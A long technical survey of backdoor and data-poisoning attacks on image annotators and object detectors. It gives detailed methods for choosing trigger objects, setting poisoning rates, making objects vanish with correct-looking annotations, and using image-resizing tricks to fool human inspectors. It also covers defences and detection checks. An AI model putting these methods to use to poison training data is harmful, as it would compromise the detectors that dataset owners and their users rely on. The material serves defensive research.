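The graph records only pairs of categories, so it has no count for a person, a car and a traffic light together. It also doesn't compare the model's predictions for a particular image. After training, the weights for "traffic light" are the same whether or not an image contains a car.

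The graph may also come from poisoned data, because ML-GCN normally builds it by counting the training labels, which in this attack include the false ones. In the invented example, the attack would lower P(person | traffic light) from 50% to 29%, which is below the threshold, so that link would be deleted. It would lower P(car | traffic light) from 60% to 43%, just above the threshold, so that link would remain. The attacker would therefore change the graph as well as the labels, and the effect on the backdoor is hard to predict.

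Another possible explanation is the way ML-GCN processes images, rather than its graph. ML-GCN reduces the whole image to one summary before it scores any category, while ML-Decoder gathers features separately for each query. A small traffic light may be represented more weakly in ML-GCN's summary, which would make it easier to suppress. This would fit the clean ML-GCN's high error rate on the same images, but it is also untested. Training ML-GCN on the same poisoned labels with a clean graph, a poisoned graph and no links would help distinguish between these explanations.

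Zhu and colleagues describe later graph-based annotators that recompute the links for each image. Other objects in a scene can directly affect such an annotator's prediction for a traffic light, so these models would be a better test of the hypothesis.

### What adversarial examples add

Research on adversarial examples offers indirect evidence that learned correlations can make a model more vulnerable. *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2021) studies attackers who try to flip as many labels as possible with one small change to the input.

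Their analysis uses a linear model in which each category j has a weight vector w<sub>j</sub> and a true label y<sub>j</sub> of 1 or −1. The attacker can increase the model's total error score by at most the size of the change multiplied by the greatest length that the sum of the vectors y<sub>j</sub>w<sub>j</sub> can have over any subset of the categories.

Suppose two categories have weight vectors of length 1. If the vectors y<sub>j</sub>w<sub>j</sub> are at right angles, their sum has length √2 (about 1.41). If they point the same way, the sum has length 2, and a change that pushes one label towards the wrong answer pushes the other equally. Training on correlated labels tends to align the vectors. Yang and colleagues call label correlation a double-edged sword because it improves accuracy on clean data but lets an attack spread from one label to another.

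The finding doesn't apply directly to backdoors, because Yang and colleagues' attacker wants errors to spread. A backdoor attacker may want to hide only the traffic light. Strong correlations could then make the model miss the car too, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

### Checking labels against each other

Contradictory labels can reveal an attack. In their work on adversarial examples, Mahmood and Elhamifar looked for such contradictions by arranging categories in a tree using WordNet, a database of relations between words. Their check flags any output that includes a parent category without any of its children, or a child without its parent.

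They attacked one label at a time and applied the check to the whole tree. For ML-GCN, the share of successful attacks it caught depended on what the attacker did with the other labels:

| Attack | VOC | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the target and ignore all other labels | 71.9% | 95.2% |
| Flip the target and hold all other labels fixed | 94.9% | 84.2% |
| Flip the target and its related labels, and hold the rest fixed | 0% | 0% |

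The third attack still succeeded on at least 99.6% of images, so the check only works against attackers who don't plan for it. The first attack was easier to detect on ML-GCN than on two annotators without a label graph, where the check caught 37% to 43% on VOC and 59% to 80% on NUS-WIDE. Mahmood and Elhamifar attribute this to ML-GCN explicitly learning how labels relate. A label graph can therefore help defenders detect an attack, even though it may also help the attack spread.

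This check would miss the label-only backdoor on MS-COCO, because a street labeled with a person and a car but no traffic light breaks no rule about parent and child labels.

A check of co-occurrence in the training labels could do better. In the example, the poisoned labels still include traffic lights with people and traffic lights with cars, but never all three together. If 17% of photographs with a person and a car really contain a traffic light, the chance of finding none in 900 such photographs is practically zero. On VOC the gap would be even more obvious, because no training photograph would be labeled with both "person" and "car". If the owner computed ML-GCN's matrix from those labels, it would contain a zero for that pair.

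Chen and colleagues tried seven defences, but none compares label counts in this way. The attacker could respond by leaving some photographs correctly labelled, though these would teach the model to report the traffic light and so weaken the backdoor.

### Searching existing datasets for trigger objects

In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) use co-occurrence to find ordinary objects that could serve as triggers. They wanted to make research on physical triggers easier, since an earlier study of faces had required more than 3,000 new photographs. Large public datasets already contain many images in which one object appears beside another, and relabelling those images turns them into poisoned training data.

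The method treats the dataset as a network. Each category is a point, and the link between two categories records how many images contain both. A good trigger appears often and with many other categories, so the researchers use four standard measures of centrality to find the most central points. They then choose classes that often appear with the trigger but rarely with each other. For the trigger "jeans" in the Open Images dataset, these include guitar, motorcycle, umbrella and horse. An image of a guitar alone keeps the label "guitar", but one that also contains jeans gets the attacker's label.

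The researchers rejected triggers related to people, such as "man" or "human hand", because these would activate the backdoor by accident. Chen and colleagues' triggers include "person" and have this problem.

Wenger and colleagues trained classifiers with one label per image and poisoned 20% of the training data. The table shows averages for three triggers from Open Images.

| Training data | Accuracy on clean images | Triggered images given the attacker's label |
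|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 79% | 0% |
| Backdoor, classes chosen to avoid overlap | 72% | 68% |
| Backdoor, overlap allowed | 58% | 63% |

Correlations between labels helped the researchers find the trigger, but correlations among the other classes could lead the model to learn the wrong one. If guitars and umbrellas often appeared together, the model could associate the attacker's label with an umbrella instead of the jeans. Avoiding such overlap improved both the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy on clean images. Even then, the backdoor failed on about a third of triggered images and lowered clean accuracy by seven points, more than most attacks with artificial triggers do.

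Wenger and colleagues' results suggest that triggers made of category combinations can sometimes work on models with one label per image, although Rong and colleagues call them completely unsuitable for such models in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*. An image's single training label may not cover, for example, the jeans someone is wearing, but a labeller can see them in the photograph and falsify the label accordingly.

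## What does unbalanced training data allow or prevent?

Unbalanced data restricts attackers who want to hide an object, because they can use only images that contain it. Attackers who want the model to report an extra object can use almost any image. Imbalance also makes the usual poisoning rate misleading. The label-only attack on MS-COCO falsified the labels of only 1.5% of the training images, but it removed at least about 30% of all "traffic light" labels.

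### Three kinds of imbalance

*Toward Robustness in Multi-label Classification* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2024) measures two kinds of imbalance in datasets for image annotation models. The first is the number of images with the most frequent category divided by the number with the rarest. The second is the number of "no" labels divided by the number of "yes" labels across all images and categories. The last column of the table is derived from the second ratio.

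| Dataset | Most frequent to rarest category | "No" to "yes" labels | Share of images with an average category |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 14 to 1 | 13 to 1 | 7% |
| MS-COCO | 339 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 4% |
| DeepFashion (clothing) | 239 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 25% |

Unbalanced training data gives a model few examples of the rare categories. Dataset Ninja, a website with statistics on public datasets, counts 66,808 MS-COCO images with a person, while the rarest category appears in only about 200. Song and colleagues trained an annotator on MS-COCO with a standard method and grouped the categories by frequency. Its mAP was 86.9 for categories with more than 10,000 images and only slightly lower, at 84.5, for those with 1,000 to 10,000, but it fell to 64.3 for those with fewer than 1,000.

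Because most labels are "no", training pushes an annotation model towards answering "no". Standard training adds up a separate error for each category: −log(p) if the label is "yes" and −log(1 − p) if it is "no", where p is the probability the model gives to the category. On MS-COCO, a model that answered "no" to everything would be right 96% of the time. An attacker who deletes labels reinforces this tendency, while one who adds labels has to overcome it. Deleting might therefore be easier, but Chen and colleagues, who built the label-only attack, give exact success rates on images only for deletion.

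Detectors have a third imbalance, between background and objects. In an average MS-COCO image, about 13 of DETR's slots are empty for each one that is filled, and Faster R-CNN's anchors outnumber the objects by thousands to one. DETR corrects for this imbalance by giving empty slots a tenth of the weight of filled ones. This may also make objects harder to hide, because a slot left empty by a deleted box then has less effect on training. The lower weight could be one reason why the disappearance attack on DETR in *DETOUR* used a poisoning rate of 70%, though nobody appears to have tested this.

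Corrections for imbalance can also help an attacker. Asymmetric loss, a common correction for annotators, reduces the weight of "no" labels that the model already gets right. With the settings Song and colleagues used, it multiplies the error on a "no" label by (p − 0.05)<sup>4</sup>, where p is the probability the model gives to the category. If a model is 90% sure that it sees a traffic light and the attacker has deleted the label, the multiplier is 0.52. For an absent category with a p of 20%, it is 0.0005. The correction therefore removes nearly all the weight of most correct "no" labels but only about half the weight of the false one.

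Song and colleagues warn that this kind of weighting can make a model overfit to wrong labels. When they mislabelled 40% of the objects in MS-COCO, mAP on the rarest group of categories fell from 67.5 to 55.6 with asymmetric loss and from 64.3 to 48.0 with the standard method, so the experiment doesn't show that the weighting makes wrong labels more harmful. The errors were also random, whereas a backdoor's false labels follow a consistent pattern that a model can learn.

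### A menu of poisoning rates

A label-only attacker can poison only images that already contain the trigger. The trigger is a combination of categories, so the highest possible poisoning rate depends on which combination the attacker chooses.

The table applies this to the invented set of 10,000 photographs from the previous section, 500 of which contain a traffic light. The attacker wants to make the annotator miss the traffic light.

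| Trigger | Images | Highest poisoning rate | Share of "traffic light" labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| car, traffic light | 300 | 3% | 60% |
| person, traffic light | 250 | 2.5% | 50% |
| person, car, traffic light | 150 | 1.5% | 30% |
| person, car, traffic light, truck | 60 | 0.6% | 12% |
| person, car, traffic light, dog | 3 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

A trigger that combines several object categories can't appear in more images than its rarest category does. In the real MS-COCO, cars appear in about 10% of the labelled images, so a trigger that includes a car can appear in at most about 10% of them. A trigger that includes the rarest category can appear in at most 0.2%.

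The attacker can poison a smaller share of the training data than the share that contains the trigger by falsifying the labels of only some of those images, though the correctly labelled ones would weaken the backdoor. An attacker who can add images is not limited by how often the trigger already appears. Chen and colleagues, for example, added images in which they had pasted televisions onto cars.

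Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the poisoning rate by training ML-Decoder on MS-COCO with five triggers of the same length that occur in different numbers of images. Attack success rose smoothly with the poisoning rate, while mAP stayed steady. They conclude that a rate of 1.5% is enough for an effective attack. However, each rate used a different trigger, so some of the differences in success may be due to the categories. A cleaner test would use one common trigger and falsify the labels on a growing share of its images, although fewer of those images would then be correctly labelled as the rate grew.

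### How many traffic lights lose their label

Chen and colleagues' MS-COCO training set has about 80,000 images, so at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, about 1,200 images lose their "traffic light" label. The attack removes a share of the category's labels equal to the poisoning rate divided by the share of images that contain the category.

Dataset Ninja's table lists only the ten most frequent categories in MS-COCO, and "traffic light" isn't among them. The tenth, "bench", appears in 5,805 of about 122,000 labelled images, or 4.8%, so traffic lights must be rarer than that. If they are as common in the training set as in the whole dataset, at most 3,800 training images contain one, and the attack removes the label from at least 1,200 of them, or about 32%. Chen and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 1.4% in their appendix, which would lower that share to 29%.

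The same 1,200 changes look very different depending on what they are compared with:

| Compared with | Share changed |
|---|---|
| All 6.4 million "yes" and "no" labels | 0.02% |
| All "yes" labels | about 0.5% |
| All training images | 1.5% |
| Training images with a traffic light | at least about 30% |

An inspector who checked 100 random training images would expect to find one or two false labels, but would expect about 30 if the images were drawn only from those that really contain a traffic light. The inspector would have to find those images without relying on the labels, for example by running a separately trained model on the images.

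With the same trigger, deleting "car" labels instead would have removed about 14% of them, and deleting "person" labels would have removed less than 3%. But the model would have trained on many more correct examples of the object the attacker wants it to miss.

On VOC 2012, the label-only attack removed an even larger share. The 5% of images whose labels Chen and colleagues falsified all contain a car, and the car-only images from their television experiment make up about another 4%. Cars therefore appear in at least 9% of the images, so the attack removed at most 56% of the "car" labels. The true share is lower because some other images show a car with another object but no person. Still, the loss of these labels helps explain why average precision for "car" fell by about 20 points when Xu and colleagues repeated the attack.

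A disappearance attack can't reach a poisoning rate of 1.5% for the rarest categories. If a category appears in 200 of 122,000 images, deleting all its labels would poison only 0.16% of the images. A generation attack doesn't have this limit because it depends on how common the trigger is. The attacker could add the rarest category to all 1,200 images that contain a person, a car and a traffic light. But the training set would contain only about 130 genuine examples of that category, so about 90% of its labels would be false, and counting the labels would reveal a sudden rise.

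### Hiding sheep

Chan and colleagues used "person", the class with the most objects, as the target in their main experiments on detectors. They then repeated all four attacks with a rarer target, "sheep". The table shows their results for Faster R-CNN on VOC.

| Attack | Poisoning rate, "person" | Poisoning rate, "sheep" | ASR, "person" | ASR, "sheep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 10% | 10% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
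| Regional misclassification | 30% | 30% | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Global misclassification | 30% | 30% | 61.5% | 69.4% |
| Disappearance | 20% | 1% | 67.3% | 37.2% |

The generation and misclassification attacks worked about as well with sheep as with people, or better. They don't need real sheep, because the attacker can add false "sheep" labels to other images, but these labels make a rare class common in the training data. If the attacker poisons 30% of the images, every object in those images is labeled "sheep". The dataset's owner would notice this if they knew roughly how many sheep to expect, while the same number of false "person" labels would stand out less.

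Chan and colleagues attribute the weaker disappearance attack to the shortage of sheep. They write that they changed only one setting at a time in these tests, but in their table the poisoning rate also fell from 20% to 1%. The result therefore can't show whether the attack weakened because it is harder to train a detector to miss a rare class or because the detector was trained on too few poisoned images.

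A class's rarity would limit the poisoning rate, because the attacker has to put the trigger on real sheep. An average VOC category appears in only 7% of images, and a less common one could hardly supply a poisoning rate of 20%. Chan and colleagues found that the poisoning rate strongly affects all four attacks, so cutting it from 20% to 1% could by itself account for much of the fall in attack success. Repeating the attack on "person" at a 1% poisoning rate would show how much, but they report no such test.

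Even at 1%, the triggers made the backdoored detector miss 37.2% of the sheep, compared with 4.7% for a detector without a backdoor. Average precision for "sheep" fell from 81.9 on clean images to 58.2 on images with triggers. Having few training examples makes a class harder to target with a disappearance attack but doesn't fully protect it.

### Choosing the images in each training batch

An attacker who controls training can show the detector the same images as often as they like, so a class being rare no longer limits how often the detector sees poisoned examples of it. Lu and colleagues, whose AnywhereDoor attack lets the attacker choose the error after training, found that the most frequent classes were the hardest to attack under these conditions, but they give no figures for each class. This finding is consistent with the idea that the low poisoning rate was the main obstacle in the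 sheep experiment, although the two attacks differ in many other ways.

Lu and colleagues describe two imbalances that interfere with their attack. VOC contains 21 times as many people as buses, so if the attacker picks training images at random, the detector may not be trained enough on the errors that involve the most frequent classes. Some classes also tend to appear together. For example, a poisoned image meant to teach the detector to miss chairs may show a person sitting on one. The person keeps a correct box, so the image also trains the detector to find people when a trigger is present. This can weaken its learned tendency to miss people.

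Their solution, strategic batching, changes which images the attacker poisons at each training step. A batch is the small group of images a model processes before its weights are updated. AnywhereDoor uses one part of each batch for normal detection and the other for the backdoor, and selects the images for the backdoor part using two rules:

- Images with frequent classes have a higher chance of selection, so the detector gets more practice at errors involving those classes.
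- Images have a lower chance of selection if they contain classes that have often appeared in recent poisoned images without being the target.

The rules for selecting photographs can conflict. A photograph of a person on a chair is more useful for teaching the detector to miss people than for teaching it to miss chairs, so the attacker has to keep adjusting the selection during training.

Lu and colleagues report that attacks aimed at particular classes failed without strategic batching. But their test removed the rules for class frequency and co-occurrence together, so it doesn't show which matters more.

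An attacker who only supplies data can't adjust batches during training, but could still choose which images to poison before releasing the dataset, for instance by avoiding photos where a common object appears beside the target. Lu and colleagues did not test how much of the benefit this would keep.

### Long-tailed data, so far studied only in classifiers

A dataset is long-tailed if a few "head" classes have most of the images and many "tail" classes have very few. Two studies examine backdoors in models trained on long-tailed data, but only in classifiers, and their results seem to conflict on whether imbalance helps the attacker.

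Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* that unbalanced training data hinders backdoor attacks. If an attacker picks images to poison at random, most come from head classes, the ones with the most images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker would poison about 50 images from a class of 5,000 and perhaps one from a class of 50. The classifier then has little chance to learn that the trigger also applies to the smaller class.

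The choice of target label causes further problems. If the target is a tail class, poisoned images can outnumber genuine ones. If it is a larger class, the numbers may be similar, and the classifier must learn two very different kinds of image under one label. Developers also often compensate for scarce data by heavily distorting the training images, which can damage the trigger. Pang and colleagues consider an attacker who controls training and protects the trigger by distorting poisoned images less than clean ones. They tested this on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images.

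In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) find that imbalance helps the attacker. (This is not the Lin who proposed the composite attack.) Their attacker takes images from the minority classes, adds a trigger and relabels them as the majority class. In tests on MNIST digits, the attack's success rate rose as they made the dataset more unbalanced while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed. They attribute this to the classifier's existing bias towards the majority class.

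But they created the imbalance by removing minority images, so the same number of poisoned images made up a growing share of those that remained. In one version of the test, the attacker poisoned 18 images from nine minority classes. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, so these were 0.03% of the minority images in the balanced dataset. At an imbalance of 100 to 1, each minority class would have about 60 images, and the 18 would be 3.3% of the minority images.

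Lin, Yu and colleagues also found unbalanced datasets more vulnerable at a fixed overall poisoning rate, but the share of minority images poisoned still rises with the imbalance. At an overall rate of 0.3%, the attacker would poison about 0.3% of the minority images in the balanced set and 3.6% when the imbalance is 100 to 1. The classifier's bias may well contribute to the vulnerability, but the larger share of poisoned images in the attacked classes may also contribute.

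The two studies are compatible because their attackers choose images differently. Random selection picks few images from small classes, but an attacker who targets those classes can poison a large share of their images by altering only a few. An attacker who can change only labels has less choice than either, since the trigger determines which images they can use.

Imbalance also made existing defences less reliable in tests by Lin, Yu and colleagues. Activation clustering, which looks for unusual groups in a model's internal responses, found 61.8% of poisoned images at an imbalance of 2 to 1, 31.5% at 100 to 1 and 0.1% at 200 to 1. Another method, SCALE-UP, still found every poisoned image at 100 to 1, but it also flagged 84.3% of clean images. Lin, Yu and colleagues explain that many defences depend on statistics for whole classes, which are unreliable when a class has few images.

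Their alternative examines each image separately. It adds random noise to the image several times and measures how much the classifier's probabilities change. Poisoned images tend to change less, because the trigger keeps pushing the classifier towards the attacker's label. The method flags an image as suspicious if its average change falls below a threshold calculated from clean images. It compares one set of class probabilities per image, so it would need changes to handle a detector that returns a varying number of boxes.

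The majority-class finding may not carry over to annotators or detectors. The majority answer for nearly every category in an annotator is "no", so if the finding held, hiding an object would probably be easier than inventing one. Chan and colleagues found the opposite with detectors. Testing the idea on an annotator would require disappearance and generation attacks that use the same number of false labels and target equally common categories.

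## How is a detector taught to overlook an object, even with correct annotations?

A detector has to treat most of every image as background, a class that a standard classifier doesn't have. An attacker can therefore make an object vanish by training the detector to label it as background. The simplest way is to remove the object's box from the training annotations. Two teams have made objects vanish with annotations that an inspector would accept as correct, one by putting triggers in empty parts of the training images and the other by hiding an extra person who appears only when the training software resizes the image.

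### Background in the loss function

During training, a detector compares its candidate boxes with the annotations and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are. In the second stage of Faster R-CNN, the classification loss for a candidate is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the candidate's correct label. For any candidate that doesn't match an annotated box, the correct label is "background".

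With correct annotations, the loss for each candidate around the car in the street photograph is −log(p<sub>car</sub>). If an attacker relabels the car as a truck, the loss becomes −log(p<sub>truck</sub>). If they delete the box, it becomes −log(p<sub>background</sub>), a term that a classifier's loss doesn't have. In each case, training raises the score of the class in the formula and lowers the others.

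Detectors that score each class independently, such as FCOS, mark background by giving every class a low score. In simplified form, the loss for an unmatched candidate is −log(1 − p<sub>k</sub>), summed over all classes k. If the attacker has deleted the car's box and the detector still gives "car" a probability of 0.9, that class alone adds 2.3 to the loss, compared with 0.1 at a probability of 0.1. Training only has to lower the "car" score to make the car vanish, whereas turning it into a truck also requires raising the "truck" score.

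An attacker who controls training can write this lesson into the loss directly. In BadDet+, Dunnett and colleagues add a penalty for each predicted box that overlaps a triggered object:

−log[1 − σ(z − τ)]

Here z is the raw score for the object's true class, τ is a threshold, and σ is the function that converts a raw score to a probability. When τ is zero, the penalty for a triggered car is the same term that FCOS's loss applies to "car" on empty road. Dunnett and colleagues use the same penalty for both disappearance and misclassification, and the rest of the loss determines whether the detector learns to predict background or the attacker's chosen class.

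Making an object disappear is harder in one respect than getting it misclassified. A detector usually proposes many boxes around an object, and the attacker has to suppress all of them, as Ma, Li and colleagues point out in *MACAB* (2022). A misclassification attack usually counts as successful if just one box has the false class.

### Shrinking boxes to nothing

The disappearance attack in *BadDet* hides objects of one class, such as people. Luo and colleagues wanted a trigger that would hide any object, so they shrank the boxes of patched objects to zero size, whatever their class, and left each object's class and centre point unchanged. A box with no area has an IoU of zero with every candidate box, so the candidates around the object no longer match anything and should count as background.

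The table shows their results for three detectors on MS-COCO with 5% of objects poisoned.

| Detector | mAP on clean images, no backdoor | mAP on clean images, backdoor | mAP on triggered images, no backdoor | mAP on triggered images, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 36.9 | 35.2 | 10.6 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| TOOD | 41.7 | 41.1 | 39.2 | 13.5 |

The pattern on the patch made little difference. With three other patterns, the backdoored Faster R-CNN scored between 8.8 and 10.4 on triggered images. The retest by Dunnett and colleagues showed that these low scores don't prove the objects vanished. In the same retest, deleting the boxes hid objects about as often as shrinking the boxes did.

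Luo and colleagues argue that the attack would pass human inspection because annotators often overlook objects, especially in crowded images. This argument is good when the attacker deletes a box but weaker when the attacker shrinks it to zero width, since an automated check would find such a box. In either case, an inspector who opened the image could see an object with a patch on it and no box around it.

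### Triggers in empty background

An attacker can keep the annotations correct by putting the trigger where a training image has no object. For example, a trigger pasted onto empty sky should have no box. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) use this in *Attacking by Aligning* to teach a detector to treat the trigger as background. At test time, the attacker puts the trigger on an object, and the detector treats the object as background too.

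The attack is based on the loss function of YOLO detectors, which learn a confidence score for each candidate box. If a candidate is responsible for an object, its target confidence is the IoU between its box and the real one. Otherwise the target is zero, and the loss includes (C − 0)<sup>2</sup>, where C is the detector's confidence. A trigger placed in the background during training therefore always has a target of zero. Faster R-CNN's region proposal network learns a similar distinction between object and background.

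In the main experiments, the trigger is a square of random noise. Cheng and colleagues scattered five copies over each poisoned MS-COCO image so that none touched an annotated box or another copy. To test the backdoor, they put the trigger in the centre of an object and checked whether the detector still found the object. They tested only objects that the same detector had found without the trigger. Each object's box also had to be at least five times as wide and as tall as the trigger, so the trigger covered at most 4% of the box.

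An attacker can also make a detector report an object that isn't there without changing the annotations. In this generation attack, the attacker places the trigger in the centre of every object of a chosen class in the training images. One experiment used "hair dryer", which appears in only 0.16% of the training images. The detector learned to connect the trigger with hair dryers and reported one when the trigger appeared on empty background.

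| Detector | Images poisoned for disappearance | ASR, disappearance | Objects missed by a clean detector | ASR, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 6.6% | 99.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 2.5% | 96.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 2.5% | 91.9% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 1.6% | 94.2% |

On clean images, mAP fell by less than one point in every case. Cheng and colleagues also highlight a 92.6% success rate with only 5% of images poisoned, but that result is for disappearance on YOLOv3, and the rate fell to 43.9% with 1% poisoned. The Faster R-CNN and DETR results required triggers in every training image. Dunnett and colleagues retested the disappearance attack in 2026 with triggers scaled to the size of each object and found far lower success rates, between 32% and 38% on three detectors.

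The annotations are correct, but the images contain visible squares of noise. When Cheng and colleagues made the trigger less obvious, the disappearance attack still succeeded 98.7% of the time with the patch blended in at 50% strength, and 99.3% of the time with one patch per image instead of five. But they poisoned every training image in both tests, so it is unclear whether a faint or single patch would work with only 5% of the images poisoned.

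This attack also gives the attacker less choice than the one in *BadDet*. The detector treats any object with the trigger on it as background, so the attacker can hide any object but can't make the backdoor work on cars and not on people. However, a single detector can learn two triggers: one pattern hid objects with a 92.0% success rate, and another made the detector report nonexistent hair dryers with a 98.7% success rate.

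Cheng and colleagues noticed that the disappearance attack was highly successful after one pass through the training data, while the generation attack took slightly longer. They suspect that a detector learns to associate a trigger with background more easily than with an object class, because much of the background is simple texture such as brick, sky and calm water. The number of triggers could also explain the difference. At a poisoning rate of 10%, one pass through MS-COCO contains about 59,000 background triggers, whereas only about 190 images contain a hair dryer.

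### Why correct labels are a bigger obstacle with classifiers

An attacker who wants a classifier to label things "bird" can put the trigger on photographs of birds and leave their labels correct. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tried this on CIFAR-10, but even with triggers on a quarter of the target class's training images, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The classifier can already recognise the bird from its shape and feathers, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger.

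Turner and colleagues therefore made the poisoned images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One method uses an image generator to blend the picture slightly towards another class, and the other adds small adversarial changes computed to mislead a separately trained classifier. A person still sees a bird, but the classifier needs the trigger to get the label right. With the adversarial changes, poisoning 75 images, or 0.15% of the training set, made the attack succeed more than 50% of the time for half of the classes. When the researchers removed the trigger from the poisoned images, the classifier's loss on them stayed high throughout training, which suggests that it had relied on the trigger.

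Background is a more convenient target because it is in almost every image, and an attacker can add a trigger to it without finding or altering objects of a target class. The detector also evaluates an image region by region. A trigger patch in an empty sky may be the only distinctive thing in a candidate box centred on it, whereas a classifier processes a trigger in the corner of a bird photograph along with the whole bird.

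It is less clear why the detector learns anything from these patches. An empty sky is already easy to recognise as background, so by Turner and colleagues' reasoning the detector could ignore the trigger. One possibility is that early in training the detector mistakes the high-contrast noise for an object, and the loss then trains it not to. Cheng and colleagues did not test this directly. Their maps of the detectors' internal scores show that a trigger on an object lowers the score for an object being present, but not how the detectors learned this.

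Turner and colleagues also found that adding a little random noise to the poisoned images helped their attack, but adding a lot made it fail. They suggest that when the poisoned images have few recognisable features left, the classifier learns to use the trigger only when such features are missing. The background attack may have the same weakness. During training, the trigger appears where there is no object, such as in an empty sky, but at test time it has to outweigh the features of a real car. This may be why DETR still found about half of the triggered objects even though every training image contained triggers.

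In the generation attack, the trigger is in the same training box as a real hair dryer, so the detector could ignore the trigger, as the classifier did with the birds. But Cheng and colleagues put the trigger on every hair dryer in the training set. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every training image of a class, the classifier relied completely on the trigger and misclassified every clean test image of that class. The backdoored detectors may likewise have stopped recognising hair dryers without a trigger. This would barely lower the published mAP, which is an average over 80 classes.

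### Images that change after inspection

Ma and colleagues (not the Ma who studied frisbees and dogs) hide a wrong annotation from an inspector by making the image change after inspection. Their paper calls the attack MACAB in its 2022 version and TransCAB in its 2023 version. A detector such as YOLOv4 takes images of a fixed size, often 416 by 416 pixels, so the training software shrinks larger photographs. Common resizing methods calculate each new pixel from a few of the old ones and ignore the rest. By altering those few pixels, an attacker can make a large image that looks ordinary but shows something else when shrunk. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) had already used this weakness to keep annotations correct in an attack on models that find lane boundaries.

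The trigger in MACAB is a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear. Ma and colleagues photographed a person wearing it among other people and objects, then used an editing tool to remove that person from a larger copy of each photograph. They computed the smallest change to the larger copy that would make it look like the original photograph when shrunk. Someone inspecting the larger copy sees, for example, a person and a bicycle, each with a correct box. After resizing, the image also shows the person in the bear T-shirt, who has no box, so the detector learns to treat that person as background.

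The large and small versions of an image have to show the same scene so that the boxes around the other objects still fit after resizing. When Ma and colleagues hid the target photographs in unrelated VOC images, the trigger also made the detector miss other people and objects, because their boxes were in the wrong places during training.

In a misclassification attack, the visible image shows a dining table with a correct box, and the shrunken image shows the person in the T-shirt in the same position. The detector learns to label that person "dining table". With unrelated images, this attack failed almost completely because the box no longer surrounded the person.

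Ma and colleagues trained detectors on 14,041 VOC images and measured success on videos of people wearing the T-shirt. With 20 poisoned images, or 0.14%, the disappearance attack on YOLOv4 worked in about 90% of video frames. Two random sets of 20 images gave rates of 59% and 94%. The better set had more people facing the camera and covered the scenes more evenly, so the researchers chose later sets with the same traits.

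The poisoned images contain nothing specific to one detector, so the same set can attack several, provided they use the same input size:

| Poisoned images | First detector | ASR | Second detector, same images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | YOLOv4 | 91.6% | YOLOv3 | 86.4% |
| 20 | YOLOv4 | 95.2% | CenterNet | 36.1% |
| 28 | CenterNet | 83.6% | YOLOv4 | 99.0% |

On YOLOv4, misclassification needed more poisoned images than disappearance did. It succeeded in about 50% of frames with 20 images and 98% with about 70. Ma and colleagues explain that a person without a box appears in many of the candidates that count as background, while a person with a box appears only in the few that match the box. On Faster R-CNN, 20 images were enough for a misclassification rate of about 93%, but the disappearance attack failed even with 3% of the images poisoned. Ma and colleagues think it failed because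 Faster R-CNN trains on only a random sample of its background candidates, which rarely includes the person in the T-shirt. Chan and colleagues did hide people from Faster R-CNN, but they poisoned 20% of the images.

MACAB needs far fewer images than the background attack, probably because it trains the detector on images of a real person with the trigger and no box, which is exactly the result the attacker wants. The two tests also used different triggers, datasets and target objects, so their numbers are only roughly comparable.

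The attacker has to know the input size and resizing method, though most users keep one of a few defaults. YOLOv4 has three common sizes, and Ma and colleagues suggest that an attacker could cover all three with about 60 images. Each image takes about half an hour to create on a personal computer. An existing tool for detecting such images did poorly in a test on 34 of them. One of its three methods missed them all, another missed at least 38%, and the third missed 29% but also flagged 56% of ordinary images.

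Prevention is easier, because the owner can choose an unusual input size or first resize each image to different proportions. Ma and colleagues say that either would disrupt the attack. The owner could also inspect the images after resizing, which would reveal the person without a box. The same inspection of Cheng and colleagues' images would reveal squares of noise but no wrong annotations, because the areas without boxes contain no objects.

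## Which detector designs are easier to backdoor?

No detector design is consistently easier to backdoor. An attacker who only supplies data can succeed against one design and fail against another, and which designs are more vulnerable depends on the dataset. In the main comparison, attackers who controlled training succeeded against every design.

That comparison comes from Dunnett and colleagues, who ran several attacks on four detectors with the same trigger and the same definition of success. The trigger is a blue square whose width is a tenth of the object's shorter side, up to 24 pixels. The table lists the differences between the detectors that could matter to an attacker.

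| Detector | Class scores | Predictions matched to each object in training | How it avoids duplicate boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Independent | Many | NMS |
| Faster R-CNN | Softmax, with a background class | Many | NMS |
| DINO | Independent | One | One-to-one matching |
| YOLOv5 | Independent | One, according to Dunnett and colleagues | NMS |

The YOLOv5 entry is doubtful. One-to-one matching is meant to make NMS unnecessary, but YOLOv5 relies on NMS. This suggests that it trains several predictions for each object.

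### Hiding objects on MS-COCO

Dunnett and colleagues retested two disappearance attacks and a variant of each. Luo and colleagues' attack shrinks the boxes of triggered objects to zero size, and its variant deletes those boxes. Cheng and colleagues' attack places triggers of one size in empty background, and its variant uses random sizes. The table shows the share of triggered objects that each detector no longer found, with the detector's mAP on clean images in brackets.

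| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | (39.2) | (37.0) | (50.4) |
| Luo and colleagues, boxes shrunk | 29% (37.6) | 44% (20.4) | 98% (41.6) |
| Variant, boxes deleted | 35% (37.3) | 40% (36.6) | 97% (38.0) |
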